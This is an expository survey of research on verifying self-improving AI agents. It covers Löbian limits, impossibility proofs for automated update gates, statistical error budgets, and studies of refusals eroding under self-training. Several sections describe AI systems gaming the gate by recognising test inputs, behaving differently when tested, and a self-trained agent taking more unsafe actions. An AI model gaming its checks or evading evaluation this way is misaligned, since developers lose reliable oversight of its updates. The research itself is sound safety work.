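A designer who trusts T will accept step 2, but the agent has to prove it within T. The same principle, "if T proves it, it is true", becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" when applied to the statement 0 = 1. Since 0 is not 1, this means that T does not prove 0 = 1, and so T is consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency.

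The agent needs the principle only for statements about actions, but restricting it to those statements does not avoid the problem, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, for any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. To see why, suppose T proves the conditional but not S. Then adding "S is false" to T gives a consistent theory, T*. From the conditional and "S is false", T* proves that T does not prove S, which is equivalent to T* being consistent. T* therefore proves its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

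The agent can therefore prove step 2 only for actions that T already proves are at least as good as the fallback. If it could prove step 2 for every possible action, T would prove that no available action is worse than the fallback.

The agent could avoid step 2 by predicting exactly what the new version will do and proving that those actions are safe. But then the old version would have to do all the thinking that the new one was supposed to do better. MIRI's *New report* (2015) uses the name "Vingean reflection" for the problem of making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can predict in detail what a more intelligent mind will do.

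The obstacle doesn't affect every safety property. If the new version's code checks that each payment is within a 500-euro limit before sending it, the old version can prove that the limit will hold by analysing that code. The obstacle arises when the new version's safety depends on whatever it will prove being true.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines have this difficulty, since a machine cannot prove that a successor with the same axioms is consistent. It is also difficult for the machine to prove that a rewrite is better than continuing to search. If the axioms were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could "prove" any action good and might happen to choose the best one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is still valid, because it describes what follows once the machine has proved a target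 theorem. But a machine that reasons about its successors in this way may rarely, if ever, prove one.

### Weaker successors

One way around the obstacle is to give each version more axioms than its successor. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus the axiom "if Tₙ proves S, then S" for every statement S. An agent using T₇ can prove step 2 for a successor that uses T₆, which can do the same for one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is using T₀, and it can't justify another rewrite this way. A designer could start with T₁₀₀₀ to allow more rewrites, but each version would still have to reason from weaker axioms than the one before.

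Another suggestion is that the agent keep its belief in the soundness of its logic outside the logic. In the discussion of *escaping the loebian obstacle*, a critic replies that the logic and the belief together form a larger system. An agent with this system can trust agents that use the logic, but not agents that also share its belief, so it cannot trust itself. A defender answers that the successor needs only the logic to act well. This may be enough for a single replacement, but a successor that has to approve its own successor also needs the belief.

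### Endless delay

*A simple model of the loebstacle* observes that the strongest repairs make the agent's reasoning inconsistent, while weaker ones can let it put a task off forever, a problem Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's only goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. It can press the button now or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the goal is met, so it waits. Its later self reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. An agent that uses ZFC can't prove that its later self's proofs are reliable, so it can't complete this argument and presses the button.

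A better repair uses an infinite sequence of theories, found by Fallenstein, in which each theory proves the next one consistent. An agent can then justify any number of rewrites. Consistency is enough to trust a proof that a condition holds at every moment, provided a computer can check the condition at any given moment. Suppose a theory proved that a tank never overflows, when in fact it would overflow in minute 12. The theory could also prove the overflow by direct calculation, so it would be inconsistent.

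Fallenstein and Soares give "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world" as an example of the required form. The claim "somebody will press the button eventually" does not have this form, because no single moment can disprove it. They also show how to put expected reward into this form if later rewards count for less. Since safety invariants are claims about every moment, this is probably the most relevant of the logical repairs, although it requires a formal description of a world that a computer could simulate.

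Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also describes parametric polymorphism, which lets every version use the same theory. The axioms include a number κ but don't specify its value, so they can stay the same from version to version. If κ is above zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, the agent may accept the same statement about κ − 1. In effect, κ counts the remaining steps of trust. The drawback is that the agent's conclusions depend on κ, so it never proves the simple claim that an action is safe. According to *Vingean Reflection*, an overview of open problems, this method avoids procrastination, while an alternative called Marcello's waterfall does not.

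### Trust based on probability

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which is about proof, does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this observation to prove tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They define an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that later self. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

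The main theorem is that such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best alternative. The agent only has to know that its later self will use the same decision rule, not what that self will do. The proof shows that forcing a later choice is no better than leaving it to a rule that picks the best option.

The theorem requires strong assumptions. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one situation and may not trigger further modifications. The environment must not reward or punish modification as such. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe the results as mathematical sketches and expect even improved versions to be unrealistic. Using probability doesn't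 remove every difficulty either. Fallenstein and Soares note that an earlier probabilistic system had almost the same procrastination problem.

Even with realistic assumptions, a theorem of this kind would cover only changes the agent chooses because it expects to benefit, not a developer's weekly retraining or a change in values that comes from reflection. An agent covered by the theorem would also preserve harmful goals as reliably as good ones.

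### A limit on automated gates

Most developers check updates with test suites, reward models or automated reviewers, not with proofs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies what any automated gate can guarantee. It treats an agent as a program, which can include a neural network's weights and the code that runs them. The gate is another program, V, which takes the current agent *p* and a candidate *q* and always stops with a decision to accept or reject.

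J(p) is the true quality of an agent p, and it may be impossible to compute. A gate is sound if it accepts a candidate q only when J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts every such candidate. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can be both.

Their proof uses a simple measure of quality. An agent scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be an agent that outputs 0. The candidate *q* runs a copy of the gate to check whether it accepts *q*. If the gate accepts, *q* outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a candidate no better than *p*. If the gate rejects, *q* outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

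The same argument works for any measure that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs score higher than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. They also show that no program can do the easier task of finding just one improvement in every list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list.

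Randomizing the gate or hiding its code doesn't avoid the problem. If a gate flipped coins and was wrong at most a third of the time for any given pair of agents, a program could simulate every sequence of flips and take the more probable decision. That program would be an exact gate, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes *q* harder to construct, but *q* still exists, and whatever generates the proposals may learn to predict the gate from its decisions. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because that gate isn't fully automatic.

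An automated gate over unrestricted programs can be sound, accepting no bad updates, or complete, accepting every good one, but not both. A gate that rejects everything is sound, but a more useful sound gate accepts an update only if it comes with a valid proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that a gate of this second kind must miss infinitely many real improvements. A safety invariant requires only soundness, so the theorem allows one, but an automated gate that enforces it over unrestricted programs must also reject some harmless updates.

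### Time limits and a falling true score

The impossibility proof requires *q* to have enough time to run the gate. Real gates usually run each candidate for at most T steps, consider a fixed number of proposals and limit the time for generating each one. Such a gate takes longer than T steps to run, so a candidate that ran a copy of it could not finish in time and would score 0. Under these limits, a program can test every proposal and find an improvement whenever there is one.

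This guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the original agent solves all of them, but too slowly to count. Each update makes the agent fast at one task and unable to do another:

| Updates | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too slowly | Not solved | True score |
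|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates. Comparing each version with the original would not help, because every later version also beats it on the measured score. A fixed reference can prevent drift only in what the gate measures.

Moser and colleagues recommend periodically re-evaluating the agent with a longer limit, which reveals the loss if the limit is long enough for the slow solutions to count. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposed updates adapted to the evaluation schedule.

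### Do the limits apply to real systems?

One objection is that nobody builds agents like these. Language models don't search for a proof before they act, and *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces proofs with statistical tests because the necessary models and proofs are hard to obtain for learning systems.

The Löbian obstacle is probably not a problem for current systems. A company that retrains a model every week uses a gate that the model doesn't control, so the model never has to prove that its successor is trustworthy. Soni's release gates and Wu and colleagues' tests both keep the checker where updates cannot rewrite it. A reader commenting on *seeking collaborators*, Demski's appeal for help with research on tiling, prefers to assume a "fixed meta level" of this kind because it might make desirable properties easier to prove. The obstacle could become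 relevant if developers also let AI systems redesign the gate.

Fallenstein and Soares reply that the problem isn't limited to formal proof, since the argument about the button works for any agent that trusts its later self's reasoning enough. Limited computing power doesn't avoid the problem either. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

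Moser and colleagues' impossibility theorem is a more direct answer to the sceptic, because it covers any automated gate of the kind they model, whether or not it uses proofs. However, it is a worst-case result. For every gate there is some candidate that defeats it, but training may never produce that candidate. The theorem also allows programs unlimited running time, while most real evaluations have a time limit. Most developers already expect a gate to make mistakes, and the theorem confirms this.

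The falling true score matters more for a system such as Cursor's Composer. It can happen whenever a gate has a time limit and some quality takes longer than that to appear, even without self-reference or an adversary. For example, code might pass its tests today but be hard to maintain a year later.

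## Statistical tests that each update must pass

Developers who cannot prove that an update is harmless can test it on a sample of cases and accept a small chance of error. These chances add up over many updates. If each accepted update has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of 1,000 is unsafe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. At one update every five hours, the fastest pace Cursor has reported for Composer, 1,000 updates take about seven months.

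To keep the risk low however many updates there are, a developer has to make the tests progressively stricter. A stricter fixed standard only delays the point at which the risk becomes too high.

### Dividing an error budget

Suppose a developer will tolerate a 5% chance that a bad update ever gets through. This 5% is the total error budget, δ. The *k*-th test receives a share α_k of the budget, meaning that a bad update passes that test with probability at most α_k. The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so if the shares add up to 5% or less, the risk for the whole series is at most 5%. The errors need not be independent, which matters because each update builds on the one before. The invariant "no bad update has passed" therefore stays true forever with probability at least 95%.

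An unlimited number of tests can share a fixed error budget δ if their shares shrink fast enough. Wu and colleagues, whose Statistical Gödel Machine replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests, suggest giving the *k*th test α_k = δ/(k(k + 1)). If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first *n* shares add up to δ(1 − 1/(n + 1)). The total is 4.95% after 99 tests and never reaches 5%.

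Other schedules spend the budget at different speeds. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the simplest, which halves the share each time. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses δ/(Zk ln²(k + 1)), where Z ≈ 3.39 makes the shares add up to exactly δ. With 2 in place of Z, a natural-looking choice, they would add up to 1.69 times the budget. For δ = 5%, the shares are:

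| Test | Halving | δ/(k(k + 1)) | Sengupta's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 10th | 0.005% | 0.045% | 0.026% |
| 100th | 4 × 10⁻³⁰% | 0.0005% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000th | practically zero | 0.000005% | 0.00003% |

Stricter tests need more data, but the increase is modest. Suppose a candidate scores 5 points better than the current version on average, and the developer wants a 90% chance of accepting it. Wu and colleagues give a bound for a standard test of fixed size. By that bound, about 9,500 paired comparisons are enough for the first test under their schedule, 20,100 for the hundredth and 25,200 for the thousandth. The size of the improvement matters much more, since each of these numbers is 25 times as large for a gain of one point.

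Failed tests also use up their shares, because otherwise a developer could keep resubmitting bad candidates until one passed by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore reserve each share before anyone sees the results, and restarting the system must not reset the count.

### Algorithms that may return no solution

The tests themselves have an older origin. In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, described a class of learning algorithms that they called Seldonian, after a fictional character. The user defines a measure *g* of undesirable behaviour, with values above zero counting as unacceptable, and chooses a permitted error rate δ. The algorithm *a* must then satisfy

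Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where *D* is the training data and a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns.

A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of its data to choose a candidate and the other for a safety test, which calculates an upper bound on *g* at the required confidence. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), explains that the user can then keep the existing system.

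Thomas and colleagues tried the method on records of 43,303 students in Brazil, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Standard algorithms tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The Seldonian algorithms kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability. In a second experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with diabetes. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised it. Across 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never did so, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

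These certificates concern safety because someone can define *g* to measure a harm unrelated to the main objective, such as low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues say that the framework does not address harms the user never considered.

The guarantee covers a single run of the algorithm, so a company that runs it repeatedly also needs an error budget. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one that somebody else has already trained.

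### Betting against the status quo

In a fixed-size test, the developer chooses the number of comparisons in advance and looks at the result once. A developer who instead checks after every comparison and stops as soon as the results look good will accept far too many bad updates, because chance alone is likely to make the results look good at some point. Anytime-valid tests, which can be constructed using bets, allow checking after every comparison without this problem.

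Let *X* be the candidate's score on a fresh case minus the current version's score on the same case, so *X* lies between −1 and 1. A gambler starts with 1 euro and repeatedly stakes a fraction λ of the current total on the candidate, so each case multiplies the total by 1 + λ*X*. If the candidate is no better than the current version, *X* is zero or less on average, so the gambler's expected total never exceeds 1 euro. The running total is an e-process.

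The chance of ever reaching 1/α euros in this situation is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality (1939). Suppose α = 2.5% and the gambler stops on reaching 40 euros. The average final total is at least 40 times the chance of reaching 40. Since the average cannot exceed 1, that chance is at most 1/40. The test therefore accepts the candidate if the total reaches 40 at any point.

With a stake of λ = 0.2, a win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. A candidate that wins 65% of the comparisons will typically reach 40 euros after about 90. A candidate that wins 55% is also an improvement, but its total tends to shrink slightly, because a win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.96. With a stake of 0.1, that candidate would typically reach 40 euros after about 740 comparisons. Developers can split the money among several stakes if they choose the split before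 the test begins.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues combine such tests with an error budget and give each test a share of it. Their main theorem is that if each test's chance of wrongly accepting an update, given everything that happened before the test, is no more than its share, then the chance of ever accepting an update that fails to improve the score is at most δ.

The test compares each candidate with the version it would replace, as a predecessor gate does, but allows no drop in the score. With probability 1 − δ, every accepted version is better than the one before it and therefore better than all earlier versions, so the true score never falls. This requires the definition of the score and the population of test cases to stay the same throughout.

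Wu and colleagues tested the gate on choosing settings for a program that calculates integrals, simulating 2,000 runs with 40 rounds of proposals each. With only a quick check on eight cases, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was no improvement. Adding the budgeted test reduced this to zero and raised the share of problems the program solved at the end from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it took about nine times as many evaluations. Runs with an ordinary 5% limit on each test also accepted no such changes, and they used fewer evaluations than the budgeted test.

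In a second set of simulations, the budget did make a difference, reducing the share of runs with an error from between 3.4% and 4.0% under the ordinary limit to about 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, since harmful changes were very rarely accepted under either rule. But the gate with the budget also missed improvements and ended with a lower score in all four settings. In the two settings with the smallest gains, it accepted about 0.3 improvements per run, compared with 1.3 without the budget. By the tenth test, its chance of confirming a 10-point improvement was under 5%, and no test limited to 512 observations could have had more than a 15% chance.

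The third experiment trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. In each of two rounds, Wu and colleagues trained three copies of the current model at different learning rates, chose the best on one set of images, and tested it on 25,000 random draws from another set. Each test had a fixed sample size, and they checked its result only once.

In the first round, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 produced a model that corrected 3,941 of its parent's errors and made 954 new ones. The gate accepted this gain of 11.9 points. The second candidate scored 0.4 points better during selection, but in its test it corrected 401 of the first model's errors and made 405 new ones, so the gate rejected it. On 12,804 separate images, the original model scored 65.4%, the accepted one 77.35% and the rejected one 77.39%.

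The run shows that the procedure works end to end, including the step in which new proposals start from an accepted model. But two attempts provide almost no evidence about the error rate over a long series. The first decision was also easy, and Wu and colleagues note that an ordinary 5% test would have rejected the second candidate too.

In all three experiments, the certificate covers improvement on a score, not safety. A classifier can gain 12 points on average while getting worse at recognising one dangerous object. Wu and colleagues state that their theorem does not limit catastrophic losses. A developer could use a safety measure as the score, but the certificate would then cover only that measure. The budget also counts an update that does nothing the same as one that causes a disaster, as one error.

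### Certificates for agents that edit their own tools

Sengupta applies the method to an agent that repairs software. The agent's language model stays fixed, while the agent changes its instructions, step limits and other surrounding code. The gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the change in reward. It accepts the update if the bound, after a correction discussed below, is no lower than a small negative tolerance. This certifies that reward has not fallen by more than the tolerance, but again does not certify safety. Because each update can lose a little reward, losses can accumulate over many updates, as with a predecessor gate.

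The experiments hardly test the gate. They used 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. One round of the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for all the other components together, so Sengupta left it out of the runs of the full system. In a separate run with the gate on, the agent solved 36 tasks, while a control without it solved 29. According to the logs, however, the gate accepted no changes, so the agent had the same configuration as the control, and Sengupta attributes the higher count to luck. If chance can produce a difference of seven tasks, the five-task gain that Sengupta reports for the full system is also uncertain.

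In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that separates tasks the current agent fails from tasks on which it succeeds. An update must improve performance on the failed tasks enough to outweigh the largest loss the rule allows on the others, with a margin for measurement error. They prove that the guaranteed gains add up over a series of updates as long as the updates' shares of the error budget together do not exceed the total.

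This protection limits how far the agent can improve. Suppose each task either succeeds or fails, the rule allows an average change of 0.05 on previously successful tasks, and measurement errors total 0.02. Once the agent succeeds on about 93% of its tasks, no improvement on the rest can be large enough to outweigh the allowed loss, so the gate can accept no more updates. Cai and colleagues show that a rule using evidence about each candidate's actual losses can accept updates beyond this limit. Their certificate also concerns expected reward, and an average can hide where a change acts. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) argues that one accepted update may alter several parts of an agent, so a safety analysis has to examine each lasting change separately.

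### Can a gate stay safe and keep accepting improvements?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, sets one condition for safety and a second to rule out gates that simply reject everything. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the *n*-th update if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts the update if it is safe. Then

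Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

The first condition limits the total risk. The second means that the system never effectively stops improving.

Scrivens proves that many gates cannot satisfy both. The theorem covers any rule that accepts or rejects an update from a set of measured features, under three assumptions:

- No set of readings occurs among safe updates but never among unsafe ones.
- Readings do not favour safety too strongly. If *L* is the ratio of a reading's probability among safe updates to its probability among unsafe ones, then the average of L^α over unsafe updates is finite for some α greater than p/(p − 1).
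- The two distributions of readings do not change over time.

If the permitted error δₙ is at most c/nᵖ for some constant *c* and some *p* above 1, then Σ TPRₙ is finite. A larger *p* means the permitted error must fall faster.

The proof uses Hölder's inequality to show that TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β, where β = (α − 1)/α and *C* is a constant. Because β is less than 1, the acceptance rate for safe updates can fall more slowly than the error rate, but it must still fall. For example, with p = 2 and α = 3, the error rate falls as 1/n² and the acceptance rate falls at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3), so both have finite sums.

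Wu and colleagues' schedule has p = 2, so the theorem covers it. Sengupta's falls more slowly than any such power and belongs to an exception that Scrivens identifies, in which both conditions can hold. The exception helps little in practice, because Scrivens also derives a ceiling on the acceptance of safe updates that applies to any schedule and any finite number of updates. Suppose the readings for safe and unsafe updates form two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the error rates over a million updates add up to 1, the best possible gate accepts a safe update with probability 0.0087%. Even if all million updates were safe, it would accept only about 87. If the error rates add up to 0.05, it would accept about eight.

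How much this matters depends on why the curves overlap. If random noise in the test causes the overlap, more data will separate them. With 36 times as many samples, the centres would be six standard deviations apart instead of one, and the gate would accept 89% of safe updates at the same error rate. Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for tests whose evidence has a fixed maximum strength, and they note that more evidence can avoid it. Scrivens's result is most worrying when a dangerous update gives the same readings as a safe one, for instance because the danger appears only in situations the test never includes. In that case, more samples of the same kind will not help.

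Scrivens avoids this problem with a verifier that accepts an update only with a proof, so that δₙ is zero. For example, suppose a controller with weights θ₀ keeps a vehicle at least a distance *m* from every obstacle in a set of scenarios, and a change of size *s* in the weights moves the vehicle's path by at most *Ls*. Then every controller within a distance *m/L* of θ₀ is safe in those scenarios, and the verifier only has to measure how far the weights have moved from θ₀. By Scrivens's count, a verifier that accepts half of the safe updates would accept 500,000 out of a million.

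This comparison makes the verifier look better than it is, because it counts accepted updates and not how much the system improves. A system can make endless small updates inside the ball around θ₀ without getting much better, and it needs a new proof to leave the ball. For four transformer models, Scrivens calculates that the ball is large enough for between 2 and 12 training steps.

Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, varying 147,456 added weights. A model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 sampled models inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it. Scrivens estimated *L* from samples, so the zero error rate depends on that estimate. An analytical bound was available only for up to 17,408 weights.

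The theorem also does not apply if the developer restricts updates to a set in which safe and unsafe ones are easy to tell apart. Its proof does not directly cover weights that take only a fixed set of values. Over the course of about a hundred updates, an ordinary gate may still accept enough improvements to be useful.

### Reusing the test data

Wu and colleagues' theorem allows the source of proposals to learn from every earlier result, but the developer must not choose a candidate after seeing the cases that will test it. Suppose a developer scores 1,000 candidates on the same cases, and all are exactly as good as the current version. At the 2.5% level, up to 25 would pass by luck on average. If the developer submits the highest scorer with those same scores as evidence, it will almost certainly pass. On fresh cases, its chance of passing is at most 2.5%.

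New test cases are expensive to collect, so the ImageNet run drew its test images at random from a fixed pool of 49,968. Wu and colleagues prove that this is valid for accuracy on the pool, even when images recur. But a system that repeatedly receives feedback from one pool can learn its peculiarities and improve on it without improving on other data.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, identify when reuse is safe. They consider every model that the agent's rules for self-modification could lead it to, and measure the size of this family by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that models in the family can label yes or no in every possible way. If a family can produce every labelling of 100 points, some model in it will fit those points whatever their labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence of how well that model will label the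 next point.

Their main theorem is that the agent can learn reliably from a finite sample, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if the whole reachable family has a bounded VC dimension. For example, an agent might classify points with polynomials and raise the degree whenever this improves the fit. Without a maximum degree, no sample size is large enough to guarantee that good results on the sample will carry over to new data. Limiting each model separately is not enough, because a union of small families can be very large.

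One proposed gate has two requirements. The new model must beat the old one on validation data by a set margin, and it must belong to a family of models of limited size that the developer fixed before seeing that data. One validation set can then serve for any number of updates, because its error bound covers every model in the family at once. Each accepted update also lowers the true error by at least a chosen amount τ. If the error starts at 20%, the best model in the family has an error of 5%, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 15 updates.

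Large neural networks require a prohibitive number of examples. The validation error is roughly √(K/n), where *K* is the VC dimension and *n* is the number of examples. If *K* is a million, an error of one percentage point requires about ten billion examples. The guarantee also assumes that the data keep coming from the same source and that the agent cannot change the limit on the family.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that safe behaviour depends on reliable learning. If a model's capacity outgrows the supply of human corrections, it can absorb each correction as a special case and leave its general behaviour unchanged. The invariant they propose is that the system must remain correctable after any permitted change to itself. This property would be valuable, but a developer would still need a way to test for it after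 each update.

### Updates that exploit the score

Testing on fresh data protects against lucky results, but not against updates that raise the score in ways its designers never intended. Moser and colleagues describe how a system that can predict the gate learns to "optimize the gate" instead of the intended objective. For example, a coding agent might recognise the usual test inputs and return the expected answers without solving the problem. If the score rises as a result, the update is not an error under Wu and colleagues' theorem, because it did improve the declared score.

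Wu and colleagues limit only wrong acceptances, allow the gate to miss improvements, and judge each update by a score that a program can sample. Their theorem is therefore compatible with Moser and colleagues' proof that no automated gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else.

Sengupta's agent has a partial defence. It writes its own tests from the description of the fault, keeps only those that fail on the unrepaired program, and uses them to guide its search for a repair. The official tests only measure the final result, so the agent cannot tune its repair to them. Its own tests can still be wrong, so Sengupta calls a repair that passes them "promising", never "resolved".

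All these methods fail if the updated system behaves differently during testing than in use. They generalize from sampled cases to other cases of the same kind, which is valid only if the system treats both alike.

### Updates that change the cases

An update can also make its own test results out of date, even if nobody gamed the test, because other people may respond to the system's new behavior. For example, if a purchasing agent gets better at finding discounts on large orders, suppliers may start hiding higher prices inside large bundles. The test results would still be accurate for the old offers, which the agent no longer receives.

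Cai and colleagues allow for such changes by subtracting the total shift in users' tasks from the guaranteed gain. If every update brings a guaranteed gain of one point but changes 2% of the tasks, the deduction exceeds the gain and no improvement is guaranteed. They also require new reference data after each accepted update. Whenever the distribution changes, Wu and colleagues require a new argument that the sample is valid, and they warn that dividing time into periods with separate budgets does not provide one.

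Sengupta tries to account for the shift in the gate itself by subtracting εW from the estimated gain, where *W* is the distance between the rewards of the old and new versions and ε is how strongly the environment reacts to a change in the system. *W* is always at least as large as the average gain, so with ε = 0.5 the correction removes at least half of any improvement. Both versions also run on the same current tasks, so *W* cannot reflect offers that suppliers have not yet made.

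Research on "performative prediction", meaning predictions that influence what they predict, offers some reassurance. Sengupta cites a 2020 result by Perdomo and colleagues that repeated retraining stabilizes if the environment reacts weakly enough and the training objective has a suitable shape. But Sengupta sets ε by hand, knows of no way to estimate it with a guarantee during operation, and warns that the condition may fail for large language models. Sengupta also leaves open whether the budget still limits errors when an agent's updates change its own test cases.

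## Whether refusals survive further training

A gate can reject a harmful update, but it doesn't affect how often training produces one. For refusals of dangerous requests, that frequency depends on how ordinary training changes behaviour it doesn't target. Developers usually add refusals late in training, by rewarding the model for declining certain requests. Nothing outside the weights enforces them, and the certified weight regions that protect small classifiers don't yet cover the larger models trained this way, so refusals last only if later training happens not to change them.

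In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that refusals often don't survive further training. After they fine-tuned chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions, the models became more willing to answer harmful requests. The researchers studied a single round of fine-tuning by a customer, whereas a system that keeps learning after release may go through hundreds of rounds, partly on data it has produced itself.

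### Models that train themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues studied Absolute-Zero, a training method in which one model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. A computer runs the code to check each answer. The model earns rewards for correct solutions and for problems it can learn from. Shao and colleagues compared four published models trained this way, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, with the Qwen2.5 models they started from.

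Shao and colleagues sent both versions plain harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals. HarmBench has 400 such requests and SALAD-Bench about 21,300, and each comes with a model trained to classify answers as safe or unsafe. GPT-4.1 scored answers to the 300 requests in HEx-PHI from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. RedCode-Gen, which they ran on the two models built for coding, asks for 160 pieces of malicious code. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted only clear refusals.

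| Starting model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

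Safety scores fell in all 14 comparisons. Some of the drops could be chance on their own, such as the 7B Base model's drop on HarmBench, which amounts to 18 requests out of 400. But the same model's 6.2-point drop on SALAD-Bench, a benchmark over 50 times as large, is not chance. According to Shao and colleagues, safety fell even though the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

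Refusal rates fell most on requests for malicious code. The smaller Coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and one afterwards. Self-training had rewarded it for producing code that runs, but never for declining to write code. On the other tests, refusal rates fell by 3 to 12 points.

The starting models labelled Base are a weak baseline because they had only been pretrained, without the later stage in which developers normally teach refusals. The experiment therefore partly measures the loss of a tendency to refuse that was never strong. Shao and colleagues also tested AgentGen, which trains a model on planning tasks in environments generated by a language model. The AgentGen model started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had been through that later stage, and its safe rate on 2,000 agent tasks also fell.

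To track the loss during training, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero themselves for 200 steps on 7-billion-parameter Base and Coder models, measuring the safe rate on HarmBench every 10 steps. The smoothed curves slope downwards, and they conclude that the damage is cumulative. If such a run lost 4.5 points in total, as the published 7B Base model did, the average loss between two measurements would be 0.225 points, or about one request in 400. No predecessor gate could distinguish so small a loss from noise, but a comparison with the reference version would have a fair chance of detecting the total.

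### A computer-use agent that forgot to refuse

SEAgent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Another component generates its training tasks and makes them harder as the agent improves. Shao and colleagues compared the trained agent with the model it started from, UI-TARS-7B-DPO, on 140 tasks from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. The tasks cover ten kinds of risk, including harmful user instructions and phishing websites. Fixed rules determined whether the agent had completed an unsafe action, and GPT-4o judged whether it had intended to.

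The unsafe completion rate rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. If both rates were measured on all 140 tasks, the sampling error in the difference is about 6 points, so a rise of 15.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The rates for single categories, which average 14 tasks each, are much less reliable. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, stayed at zero on social media, and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots).

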